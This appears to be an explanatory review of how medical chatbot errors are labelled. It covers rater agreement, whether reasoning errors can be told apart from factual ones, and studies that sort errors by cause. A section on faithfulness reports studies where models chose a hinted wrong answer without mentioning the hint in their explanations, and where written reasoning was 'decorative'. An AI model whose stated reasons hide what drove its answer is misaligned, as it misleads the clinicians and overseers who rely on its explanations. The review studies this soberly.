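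### Checking someone else's labels

To see whether other datasets had the same problem, Cecil and Freedman used a set of medical answers from *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), published to help evaluate medical chatbots and error detectors. Clinical experts labelled its 540 answers, which cover prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Practising clinicians wrote the 108 questions, and five models answered each one (*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, 2026).

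Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on the answers and picked 124 sections where it disagreed with the published labels. Medical experts then adjudicated them:

| Disagreement | Sections | Experts found an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 flagged an error, but the MedExpert labels did not | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| The MedExpert labels recorded an error, but GPT-5 did not | 59 | 32 (54%) |

Two of the newly confirmed errors came from an answer about amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus with a needle through the abdomen. The answer said that patients usually lie with their feet in stirrups, which is wrong but harmless. It also described mild bleeding afterwards as normal, although vaginal bleeding is a reason to contact a doctor. The adjudicator rated the error about bleeding as major.

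The 78% is the share of GPT-5's extra flags that the experts upheld, not the share of errors that the original raters missed. Nobody can calculate the share missed from a sample made up only of disagreements. The definitions also differed. Yarmohammadi and colleagues' raters focused on errors that might cause clinical harm, so they could have noticed the stirrups and decided not to record them. Cecil and Freedman therefore say that their results are not an audit of MedExpert by its own standards.

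The other row of the table, which has had less attention, covers the 59 published error labels that GPT-5 disputed. The adjudicators rejected 27 of them. In one case, the original rater had objected that a scan at 20 weeks of pregnancy cannot detect all abnormalities, but the answer had not claimed that it could. These labels are also a selected group, but the result suggests that experts can mark errors that aren't there as well as miss real ones.

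### Why other studies report high agreement

An alpha of 0.15 is much lower than the agreement figures from some other studies. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for the heart failure answers, 0.92 for Colelough and colleagues' textbook questions, and at least 0.94 for one of the Arabic datasets that Alansari and colleagues used.

The rarity of errors cannot explain the difference by itself. Only 9% of the heart failure answers contained a hallucination, and Cecil and Freedman's first raters flagged about the same share of sections. At that rate, a kappa of 0.84 means that the two heart failure reviewers mostly flagged the same answers and disagreed on roughly 12 of 432.

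The reviewers in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* had an easier task in some ways than Cecil and Freedman's raters, because they gave each answer one yes-or-no label and counted only clinically meaningful statements. Cecil and Freedman's label also covered a wrong degree of certainty, risk or urgency. For example, their guidelines treated "Normal body temperature is always 98.6F" as an error because of the word "always". Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether to flag a sentence like that.

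The raters in all three studies had a reference chosen in advance, whereas Cecil and Freedman's first raters had to find their own sources, if they used any. The two heart failure reviewers also had the same training in cardiovascular surgery, while those first raters ranged from doctors to AI researchers.

High agreement is some evidence that raters are finding most of the errors. By the overlap calculation that gave 23% for Cecil and Freedman's first raters, each heart failure reviewer would have found about 85% of the errors. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers overlook different errors, and two surgeons with the same guideline may well overlook the same ones. Testing this would require a reviewer with different training, or a language model, to look for errors in the answers that both surgeons had cleared.

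## Why are reasoning errors and factual errors hard to separate?

Raters can agree that an answer is wrong and still disagree about what kind of error it contains. Morreel and colleagues gave up on counting reasoning errors and untruthful statements separately, and one of the exam questions they printed helps explain why. It asks for the approximate risk of having a child with Down syndrome at age 40, and the options are 1% (the correct answer), 3%, 5% and 10%.

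### Four wrong answers, line by line

| Chatbot and choice | Statement | Is it true? | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 10% | The risk is "1 in 100 or 10%" | 1 in 100 is, 10% is not | No, 1 in 100 is 1% |
| Bard, 3% | The risk is "about 1 in 100 (3%)" | 1 in 100 is, 3% is not | No, for the same reason |
| | About 3 in every 100 babies will have Down syndrome | No | Yes, from 3% |
| Claude Instant, 3% | The risk is "about 1 in 50 or 2%" | No | Yes, 1 in 50 is 2% |
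| | The closest option is therefore 3% | No | No, 2% is equally close to 1% |
| | By age 40, the risk is about 1 in 100 | Yes | No, it contradicts 1 in 50 |
| Claude+, 5% | At 40, the risk is 2% to 5% | No | Only in part |
| | The closest option is therefore 5% | No | No, the middle of that range is closer to 3% |

ChatGPT's answer is the simplest case: it states a correct fact, then gets the arithmetic wrong. Its next sentence correctly converts 1 in 1,250 to 0.08%, so the model could do this kind of arithmetic at least some of the time. Claude Instant combined a wrong fact with a faulty reasoning step, then gave the right figure near the end without correcting its choice. Claude+ started from a rule that the risk roughly doubles every five to six years after age 30, and put the risk at 1% at age 35. Doubling that gives about 2% at 40, so only the lower end of its range follows from the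 rule.

Morreel and colleagues printed the reasoning errors in bold, and some of their choices are debatable. In Claude Instant's answer, they bolded the sentence that gives the risk as 1 in 100, which is the only true figure for age 40 in the answer. They presumably marked it because it contradicts "1 in 50", which is false but not in bold. In Bard's answer, they bolded the sentence about 3 in every 100 babies, although it follows correctly from 3%. Another rater could reasonably call that sentence a factual error and count only the conversion before it as a reasoning error.

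### A flu vaccine in August

In another exam question, a pregnant woman asks her doctor in August when to get her flu vaccine. Bing answered that she needed it now. According to Morreel and colleagues, she should get it later, and European clinics generally don't have the vaccine yet in August. They concluded that Bing had missed the clue about the month.

That is only one explanation. The model may instead have lacked usable information about when European clinics give the vaccine, which would be a gap in its knowledge. Or it may have had that information and taken in the month, but failed to put the two together, which would be a failure of reasoning. All three explanations lead to the same advice, so a rater can't tell from the advice which one is correct.

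Follow-up questions might help separate the two kinds of error. If Bing correctly answered when European clinics start vaccinating and which month the patient came in, a gap in knowledge would be unlikely. Morreel and colleagues don't report asking such questions. Even a model that answers them correctly may not use the same facts when nothing in the original question prompts it to.

### Bad inferences usually end in false statements

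An argument with true premises and only valid steps must have a true conclusion. A false conclusion therefore means that the argument has a false premise, an invalid step or both, but a rater who sees only the conclusion can't tell which.

The labels also overlap because a bad inference usually produces a false statement. If an answer gives a risk as "1 in 100 or 10%", the arithmetic is wrong, and the claim that the risk is 10% is also false according to the medical literature. Similarly, if an answer gives the risk as both 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, at least one figure must be wrong, so the answer contains a factual error as well as a contradiction.

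This makes the overlap in the Antwerp study unsurprising, especially if the raters read only incorrect answers. An argument for a wrong option will normally end with a false statement, as Bard's did with its claim about 3 in every 100 babies. If a reasoning error led to that statement, the rater would find both the reasoning error and an untruthful statement.

A bad inference can still reach a true conclusion. Galitsky (2026), in *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, pays particular attention to claims that may be true but are badly justified. In his example, someone has a gout attack after walking in cold water, and a model explains that the cold made uric acid crystallise. The attack may well have happened, but Galitsky says that cold exposure alone does not cause one. A rater could also treat this reasoning error as a factual error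 by marking the claim "the cold water caused your attack" as false.

### One false premise, several false statements

Suppose a chatbot gives a parent this advice:

> Children need 25 mg of paracetamol per kilogram. Your child weighs 20 kg, so one dose is 500 mg. Four doses make 2,000 mg a day.

The usual single dose is 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, so the first sentence is dangerously wrong. Both multiplications are correct, but they carry the error into the next two sentences. The number and type of errors depend on how the rater treats those sentences:

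| Rule for later steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Check every statement against the medical evidence | Three factual errors |
| Check only whether each later step follows | One factual error and no reasoning errors |
| Give errors that arise from a false premise their own label | One original error and two "accumulation errors" |
| Give them the same type as the original error | Three errors, all factual |

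Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "accumulation error" in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. It describes a step in a solution that is valid but relies on at least one incorrect premise. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A model identifies these premises, and a model then checks the step against them alone. On maths problems, checking steps this way made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate. They note that earlier work had often discarded everything after the first mistake, which would also hide any new mistakes in later steps.

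The scheme needs some changes to work for medicine. It classifies errors as either mathematical or logical, because a maths problem normally includes the facts needed to solve it. It has no category for a factual error such as a wrong dose recalled from memory.

The last rule in the table comes from *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about sound recordings. If a model falsely reports a dog barking and later uses the bark to choose an answer, the later step gets the same label as the original mistake and does not automatically count as a reasoning error. A step that only restates the argument so far, without using the mistake to advance it, counts as correct. The distinction between restating a mistake and using it would be hard to apply to a chatbot's prose, where a single sentence often repeats a claim and draws a conclusion from it.

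### Unstated premises

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, but the level can take hours to rise. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient:

> Your troponin was normal an hour after the pain began, so you have not had a heart attack.

The test result is true but doesn't justify the conclusion, so this looks like a reasoning error. Another rater might write out the argument in full:

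1. Your troponin was normal an hour after the pain began.
2. A normal troponin an hour after the pain begins rules out a heart attack. *(unstated)*
3. You have not had a heart attack.

The conclusion now follows, but the second line is false. The apparent reasoning error has become a factual error, although the chatbot's words are the same.

A rater can recast any faulty inference as a factual error by adding a premise. If an answer moves from P to C, the rater adds "whenever P is true, C is true". The argument is then valid, but the added premise is false if P does not reliably lead to C. Lander University's teaching material on logic uses the same method. "You follow your heart, so you will do fine" becomes valid if we add that everyone who follows their heart does fine, but the argument is unsound because that premise is false.

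A rater who always filled in the missing premise would therefore find hardly any reasoning errors. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, come close to this position. They argue that when a model goes wrong despite starting from correct premises, either the stated premises are not enough or the model has left out a key one. Their questions included the relevant legal rules, but types of error were still hard to tell apart. When they asked GPT-4o to reproduce human labels, it often labelled misinterpretations of the rules or the case as factual hallucinations or irrelevant premises, and vice versa.

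However, raters have good reasons not to fill in missing premises automatically. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, points out that most arguments outside philosophy and mathematics are deductively invalid as stated, and that some should be judged by a different standard. For instance, "You've had a runny nose and a mild cough for two days, so you probably have a cold" is a sensible inference. If a rater adds "everyone with a runny nose and a mild cough has a cold", the argument now contains a false premise that nobody asserted. *The Problem of Missing Premises* goes further and suggests that the problem would disappear if analysts stopped forcing arguments into a rigid structure of premises and conclusion.

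The added premise may also misrepresent the model. If the chatbot correctly answers "no" when asked whether a normal troponin at one hour rules out a heart attack, it is odd to attribute the opposite belief to it. It is better to say that the chatbot had the right information and drew a bad inference. Not every step can become a premise either, because an argument must at some point move from its premises to its conclusion.

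As a compromise, Galitsky's method accepts an explanation only if some simple and plausible hypothesis would make the explanation follow from the source, and rejects it if a rival hypothesis explains the claim more simply. A human rater would apply this by adding the most charitable missing premise and checking whether it is true. That should separate harmless gaps from harmful ones, but it doesn't show whether a harmful gap is a false belief or a bad inference.

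### Clinical rules are both facts and ways of reasoning

The added premise seems natural in the troponin case because medicine has many rules of that kind. "A single early troponin test does not rule out a heart attack" is a fact students can learn from a textbook, and doctors also use it to decide what to conclude from a test result. A model without the rule will reason badly about the result, and a rater could call the mistake either a factual error or a reasoning error.

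For *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), eleven doctors helped to review 75 samples of a model's reasoning in English, Italian or Spanish. The researchers concluded that the main bottleneck was limited medical knowledge and that the most noticeable inconsistencies came from difficulty integrating clinical information "rather than from flawed reasoning per se". But many raters would call a failure to integrate information a reasoning error, in which case the same samples could support nearly the opposite conclusion.

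Exam questions are similarly hard to sort by whether they mainly test knowledge or reasoning. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them this way, but calls the task inherently subjective and aims for a practical division rather than a perfect one.

Clinical rules also change. European urologists used to advise considering sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with urothelial cancer, but they withdrew that advice. "You have this cancer, so consider this drug" was then no longer a good inference, although its logic hadn't changed. Arithmetic doesn't change like this, which is one reason to treat an outdated clinical inference as a factual error. But a rater who does so will classify much of what doctors call clinical reasoning as knowledge.

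### Two errors can leave a right answer

Errors can also offset each other. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, describe a patient with very high blood glucose, which lowers the measured level of sodium. The question asked for the corrected sodium level by a particular formula. The correct calculation and the model's were:

Correct: 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

Model: 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4

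The model used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100. The wrong coefficient alone would have given 133.8, and the missing subtraction alone would have given 139.6. Together they gave 135.4, which is closer to the correct result than either of those. The original benchmark accepted anything within 5% of the correct result, so it marked 135.4 as correct, but it would have accepted the other two results as well. In this case, the wide tolerance mattered more than the offsetting errors.

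Because the arithmetic was correct, Wang and colleagues' step-by-step marking recorded only a formula error. Under this marking, GPT-4o's accuracy on medical calculations fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, although a stricter rounding rule may explain part of the drop.

Claude Instant's Down syndrome answer could easily have ended the same way. Its false figure of 2% is equally close to 1% and 3%. If the model had chosen 1%, the answer would have counted as correct despite the same wrong fact and the same unjustified step.

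Models may rarely reach a correct answer by luck after their reasoning fails. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which is not about medicine, examined 24 pieces of model reasoning that contained an error but reached the correct answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and another seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. The main argument failed in only two cases, where the model got the right answer by luck. Raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where it is unclear whether a mistake that the model later corrects should count.

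### The written reasoning may not have produced the answer

It is also hard to tell what caused an error. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude+ all stated their chosen option before explaining it. A language model writes its tokens in order, so ChatGPT's "1 in 100 or 10%" cannot have led it to choose 10%, which it had already written. The choice may instead have led to the bad conversion.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. Information from the question can pass through the written reasoning, or it can reach the answer directly. In the second case, the reasoning may look plausible but doesn't represent the computation behind the answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it does represent this computation, though the same word can also mean that an answer agrees with a source text.

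Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on medical multiple-choice questions. They changed clinical details, such as a patient's age or the severity of a disease. In 73% of these cases, the 11 open models gave the same answer and did not mention the change in their written reasoning. For example, Llama-3.1-8B recommended acetazolamide to prevent acute mountain sickness. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

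Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, because two clinicians found it still defensible for 98.5% of a sample of edited questions. A model might also take account of a change without mentioning it. But two other tests also suggested that the models' answers depended little on their written reasoning. When Xu and colleagues deleted or altered parts of a model's reasoning and let it continue, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. For the nine open models without special reasoning training, asking for step-by-step reasoning typically gave no improvement over asking for the answer alone.

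Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the choice of answer. They do not claim that it is a false account of what does drive the choice. Most of the models they studied were small, and none is among the strongest today.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three larger commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 medical exam questions. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. An unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model hadn't used the deleted passage, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and the remaining clues may be enough to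 answer correctly.

The study's other main test is more convincing. It added a hint that a wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. Suppose a rater finds a false statement about a drug in one of these explanations and labels the failure a factual error. The label describes the text correctly, but the model probably chose the option because of the hint, and correcting the statement might not have changed its choice.

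A correct answer does not guarantee that the stated reasons contributed to it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), only 19% of the symptoms and 32% of the anatomical terms that clinical models cited drove their answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and whether the answer was correct. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as a property to be assessed separately from correctness and completeness.

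*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform a task, but also evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. A model may well need its written steps for a long dose calculation, but may not need them for a familiar exam question.

A false statement about a drug can harm a patient even if it played no part in the model's choice of answer. The cause of an error matters more to a developer who wants to prevent the next one. Raters who label an answer a "reasoning error" can describe the written argument, but they need experiments like these to determine why the model got the answer wrong.

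### Does spotting a reasoning error take medical knowledge?

Morreel and colleagues say that it does not, and for their own example they are right. Anyone can see that 1 in 100 is not 3%, or that 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 are different risks. The claim fails for clinical inferences. Compare these two statements:

> You are allergic to penicillin, so you should not take amoxicillin.

> Your troponin was normal an hour after the pain began, so you have not had a heart attack.

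Both conclusions depend on an unstated premise. The first relies on the true premise that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, and the second on a false one about troponin. A rater without medical knowledge has no basis for accepting one conclusion and rejecting the other. The same goes for the flu vaccine, because August looks plausible to a rater who doesn't know when clinics give it.

Real clinical notes contain subtler cases. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) describes a note that recommended treatment inconsistent with earlier findings about the patient's circulation. The model o1-mini missed the inconsistency, whereas physicians consistently flagged errors of this kind. Recognizing such a conflict requires knowing what the findings mean.

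Medical training may not be enough to separate the two kinds of error either. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), practising clinicians assessed long answers that GPT-4 wrote to difficult exam questions. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but their own answers matched the official key only 51% to 59% of the time. Some mismatches may reflect errors in the key or differences between British and American practice. Still, raters who can't work out the right answer will struggle to identify where the reasoning for a wrong one fails.

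Wang and colleagues compared raters' judgments of 46 answers to medical calculations. Two medical experts agreed with each other on whether the calculation step was correct 89% of the time, but experts and non-experts agreed only 67% of the time. This lower agreement is surprising because the calculation step should need the least medical knowledge. Perhaps some annotators accepted correct arithmetic on a wrong value and others did not, since the printed instructions are unclear on this. When the same people named the types of error, experts and non-experts agreed 96% of the time about arithmetic errors and 76% about values taken wrongly from the patient's notes. The non-experts were students in fields related to medicine, so people with no such background might do worse.

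The Antwerp definition refers to "clear" reasoning errors. If "clear" covers only arithmetic errors and contradictions, the claim about medical knowledge is roughly true. But the raters would then have to either count the troponin inference as an untruthful statement or not count it at all.

### Where the two can be told apart

Reasoning errors and factual errors are much easier to tell apart when the question comes with the relevant facts. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist reviewed answers for which the models had received relevant evidence. In one case, a human expert had reached the right diagnosis from the same evidence, so the radiologist could attribute the model's error to a failure to combine the details rather than to missing information. Researchers could test the flu vaccine answer similarly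 by stating in the question when European clinics start vaccinating. If the model then gave the right advice, its original error probably came from a gap in its knowledge, or at least a failure to recall the fact unprompted.

Reasoning errors and factual errors are also easier to separate when every step is visible. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) divides a medical calculation into finding the patient's values, recalling the formula and doing the arithmetic. Raters can check each part separately, and supplying the formula removes the need to recall it. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) uses nearly the same division and reports a large fall in knowledge errors after the model was given medical knowledge and trained on calculations.

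Wang and colleagues tested separate remedies for the different errors. They gave the model Llama-3.1-8B the right formula from a reference library, had it write computer code to do the arithmetic, or did both. Another model then counted the errors across 940 calculations:

| Method | Formula errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 757 | 426 |
| Formula supplied | 211 | 318 |
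| Code for the arithmetic | 776 | 91 |
| Both | 170 | 74 |

Supplying the formula cut formula errors by 72% but arithmetic errors by only 25%. Using code cut arithmetic errors by 79% and left formula errors almost unchanged. This suggests that the two labels describe different failures, since otherwise each remedy should have reduced both about equally. The model's labels matched those of experts only about three-quarters of the time for these two types, but random mislabelling would tend to hide such a difference rather than create it.

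Some of the apparent separation between reasoning errors and factual errors comes from the labelling rules. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) traces 80 errors to values taken wrongly from the notes and 66 to the program the model wrote. It attributes an error to the program only if the values were correct, so an answer with both faults counts once, under the notes. The program category also includes both factual and reasoning errors. In one case, the program used the wrong equivalent dose for a steroid, which is a factual error even though it occurred in a calculation.

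Reasoning errors and factual errors are hardest to separate where a calculation depends on clinical judgment. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, using both remedies reduced clinical misinterpretations only from 305 to 223. In one of their examples, the model treated "trace ascites", a small amount of fluid in the abdomen, as no ascites. It may not have known that a trace counts towards the score, or it may have overlooked the word. Raters can't tell which from the score it gave.

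## What have studies found when they sorted errors by cause?

Despite these difficulties, several research teams have assigned causes to medical errors, and they tend to blame reasoning more often than missing knowledge. The best-known figure comes from the November 2025 revision of *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which attributes 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. Such a figure depends on the models, the tasks they were given, and which errors the researchers counted as reasoning errors.

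### The audit behind the 64% to 72%

A temporal reasoning failure is a mistake about the order of events. Suppose a patient had been coughing for a month before she started ramipril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes a cough. A chatbot that blames the ramipril has the right fact about the drug but overlooks that the cough came first.

The percentages come from physicians who audited the models' output. The revised abstract does not explain how they decided that an error came from reasoning. An earlier version of the paper describes the annotation method in detail and gives some idea of how hard annotation is.

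In that version, Kim and colleagues used 20 case reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five models, including o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to put the key events in order, explain the laboratory results and suggest possible diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked the hallucinations and gave each one a type and a risk level from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). They could consult medical references.

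The error types included unsupported conditions, medications, procedures and times, as well as contradicted facts. These labels describe what is wrong with a statement but don't explain why the model made it.

Agreement was low even on the descriptive labels. Kim and colleagues used a measure based on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two annotators share by the number of different labels they used between them. The measure averaged 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the risk. If two annotators each applied seven labels and three matched, the index would be 3/11, or about 0.27. They call this moderate agreement, but unlike kappa, the index does not subtract the agreement expected by chance.

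One of their examples is GPT-4o's timeline for a man with bruises, weak legs and teeth that had fallen out. Three annotators objected to three different things:

| Objection | Label chosen |
|---|---|
| The timeline omits a gastric bypass six years earlier, which is crucial to the diagnosis | Other unsupported |
| It does not take account of when the patient saw a doctor before he was admitted | Condition unsupported |
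| It puts findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong times | Time unsupported |

The last two objections both concern timing, but only one received the label for time. If the later audit relied on labels like these, other physicians could have reached quite a different percentage.

### Questions that already contain the facts

A case report supplies the patient's history, examination findings and test results, so a model needs almost no medical knowledge to put the events in order. Nearly any mistake it makes in that task will therefore look like a misreading or a failure of temporal reasoning. Explaining a laboratory result or suggesting a diagnosis depends more on the model's medical knowledge.

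In the earlier version, hallucination rates ranged from 0.25% to 24.6% for ordering events, from 0.25% to 18.7% for laboratory results, and from 0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) to 22% for diagnosis. A rate of 0.25% cannot be a share of 20 responses, so the researchers must have counted something smaller than a whole response. Kim and colleagues wrote that diagnosis had the lowest rates across all models, but GPT-4o did worse on diagnosis than on laboratory results.

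They concluded that the models were relatively strong at diagnostic inference and weaker at extracting and combining facts from the text. This is hard to reconcile with the later claim that reasoning is the main problem, unless "reasoning" includes getting dates and events in the right order, as the revised wording, "causal or temporal", suggests. A reader who takes the 64% to 72% to mean that models draw bad clinical conclusions may therefore be misled.

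As with Bing's flu vaccine answer, some of the errors could have more than one cause. For example, a model failed to report that a cancer patient's lactate was very high, a sign that the tissues were short of oxygen.

A patient who asks a chatbot an open question supplies few facts, so the model has to recall most of them and has far more chances to recall one wrongly. The 64% to 72% range may therefore not hold for such questions. Heydari and Alavi also advise caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset, but they still take it as a reason to do more than add medical training data.

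Kim and colleagues asked 75 clinicians, researchers and other professionals where they had encountered hallucinations and what they thought caused them. Respondents mentioned literature reviews most often, with 38 mentions, compared with 15 for diagnosing patients. The causes they suggested most often were insufficient training data and biased training data, with 31 mentions each. These are only opinions, and they may depend heavily on the task, because people who mostly see invented papers have good reason to suspect gaps in the model's knowledge before errors in its reasoning.

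### Missed clues in gastrointestinal cases

*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* provides a more detailed breakdown. The researchers took 67 difficult cases from Chinese medical casebooks, leaving out any they could find online. All the patients had symptoms such as abdominal pain or diarrhoea, but many turned out to have diseases of other parts of the body. Seven models each diagnosed every case four times, listing several possible diagnoses and identifying the most likely one. In 928 of the 1,876 responses, none of the suggested diagnoses was correct or helpful in reaching the correct one.

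Raters assigned each of these failures one cause. Cohen's kappa was 0.859, and they settled the 77 disputed cases by discussion. Five of the gastroenterologists who had attempted the same cases also sorted their own errors:

| Source of the errors | Errors | Knowledge deficiency | Ignored a key clue | Misread a key clue | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 0% | 39.1% | 54.7% | 6.3% |
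| Claude 3 Opus | 90 | 0% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 4.2% | 72.9% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Five gastroenterologists | 224 | 64.3% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 9.4% |

For the models, "other causes" covers inadequate diagnostic reasoning and refusals to answer, so bad reasoning in this narrow sense explains at most 6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors. But one could reasonably argue that a doctor who ignores or misreads a clue is also reasoning badly. Under that broader definition, reasoning might explain all 64 errors.

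The high kappa shows that raters can sort errors consistently when they have a full case record, a known diagnosis and a short list of causes, but they may have agreed on the wrong causes. As with the unreported lactate, an error that looks like an ignored clue may come from a gap in knowledge, and two raters could easily make the same wrong guess.

This also weakens the study's most striking comparison, that knowledge deficiency accounted for 64.3% of the physicians' errors and none of the two Claude models' errors. The physicians were judging their own errors and could remember not having known about a disease, which nobody could do for a model. A physician may also find it less embarrassing to admit not knowing a rare disease than missing a clue in the notes. Still, the physicians' answers make some sense, because they blamed missing knowledge for 72.4% of their errors in cases outside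 their specialty and 49.4% of those within it.

The models probably had fewer gaps in knowledge than the physicians, since each specialist knows one field best and the models were trained on text about all of them. But the comparison doesn't reliably measure the size of the difference, because the two groups' errors were judged in different ways.

An error type can also become less common while its share of all errors rises. GPT-3.5 made 207 errors and GPT-4o made 96. The number that raters blamed on ignored clues fell from 116 to 70, but their share rose from 56.0% to 72.9%. Errors from missing knowledge fell much faster, from 40 to 4. A high share of reasoning errors in a newer model may therefore mean mainly that its other errors have become less common. All seven models are now out of date, and the balance could have shifted again.

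### Invented details and wrong diagnoses

The gastrointestinal study counted hallucinations separately from diagnostic errors, so it could test whether the two occurred together. Raters found hallucinations in 685 of the 1,876 responses (37%), with an inter-rater kappa of 0.906. The rate ranged from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of these hallucinations were invented details that supported the model's diagnosis.

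Within each model, responses with a hallucination were hardly more likely to be wrong than responses without one. The phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, ranged from 0 (no relationship) to 0.128. Only GPT-3.5 had a statistically significant result (p = 0.039), and with seven models tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

When whole models are compared, though, those with more hallucinations tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.458. That calculation treats each model's four rounds as separate data points, although the rounds of one model resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than its p-value of 0.014 suggests. Weaker models may also invent more details and make more wrong diagnoses without the invented details causing the wrong diagnoses.

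Stopping a model from inventing details might therefore make its explanations more truthful without improving its diagnoses much. Its diagnoses could also improve even if it still invented details, since a model can miss a clue and reach the wrong diagnosis without inventing anything.

### Wrong answers with both labels

Raters in the gastrointestinal study had to choose one cause for each error. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, allowed several. They gave BioMistral-7B, a small model trained on medical papers, 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers and marked 348 as incorrect. It then scored its confidence, from 1 to 5, that each incorrect answer contained each of three types of error. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a label:

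| Type of error | Share of the 348 incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 98.0% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 82.2% |
| Fabricated source | 5.2% |

The first two shares add up to 180.2%, so at least 80.2% of the incorrect answers had both labels. Morreel and colleagues reported this kind of overlap in the Antwerp answers but did not count it. Here the overlap is so large that a researcher who had to choose one label per answer could have reported almost any split between factual errors and reasoning errors.

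The 98.0% is also nearly guaranteed, because an answer that doesn't match the reference answer will normally contain a false statement. Liao and colleagues still conclude that the errors came mainly from a failure to combine evidence from the patient's records.

Their better evidence for this conclusion is that accuracy fell from 74.1% with one discharge summary to 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Each extra summary gave the model more to combine but also more to read, and a small model may lose track of a long text even when the question concerns only one line. The researchers could have tested this by adding irrelevant summaries to questions that needed only one.

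Nobody checked the error-type labels against human judgment. Three medical students reviewed 100 answers, but they judged only whether each answer was correct, and their kappa was only 0.287. Liao and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to a first-year student who marked more strictly than the other two.

An older approach is to rate each ability separately. In 2022, Google researchers evaluating Med-PaLM, an early medical model, had clinicians check each answer for signs of both good and bad comprehension, recall and reasoning. Raters don't have to choose a single cause this way, but they still have to infer each one from the text.

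### Errors that belong to the exam

Before looking for a cause, researchers need to establish that the model was wrong. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, did this for OpenAI's o1. The model answered 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and missed 63 of them. The researchers traced each missed question back to the website it came from:

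| What they found | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question needed a figure that MedQA lacked | 14 |
| The website had since corrected an ambiguity | 12 |
| The model had made a real error | 37 |

41% of the apparent errors were faults in the benchmark. One question described a three-month-old baby with a heart murmur and asked for the associated abnormality. The official answer was a missing piece of chromosome 22, but the mother's drinking during pregnancy was also a plausible answer. The website later added that the baby had muscle spasms during a blood-pressure reading, a sign of low calcium that points to the missing piece of chromosome. A rater who trusted the old answer key might have concluded that a model overlooked this clue, even though the original question did not include it.

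The share of missed questions that were faulty was nearly twice as high as in the Antwerp exam, where Morreel and colleagues found fault with five of the 23 questions that Bing missed. This share is likely to rise as models improve, because they will make fewer real errors on the same faulty exams. Researchers who sort a very strong model's errors without checking the questions may therefore attribute the exam's flaws to the model.

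Two reviewers sorted the 37 real errors into four categories: information synthesis, therapeutic decisions, diagnostic reasoning and foundational principles. They developed the categories by reading the model's written reasoning in batches of five questions and discussing it. None of the categories is named for missing knowledge, though an error about a foundational principle could come from it. A team that sets out to classify reasoning errors is likely to describe most failures as failures of reasoning.

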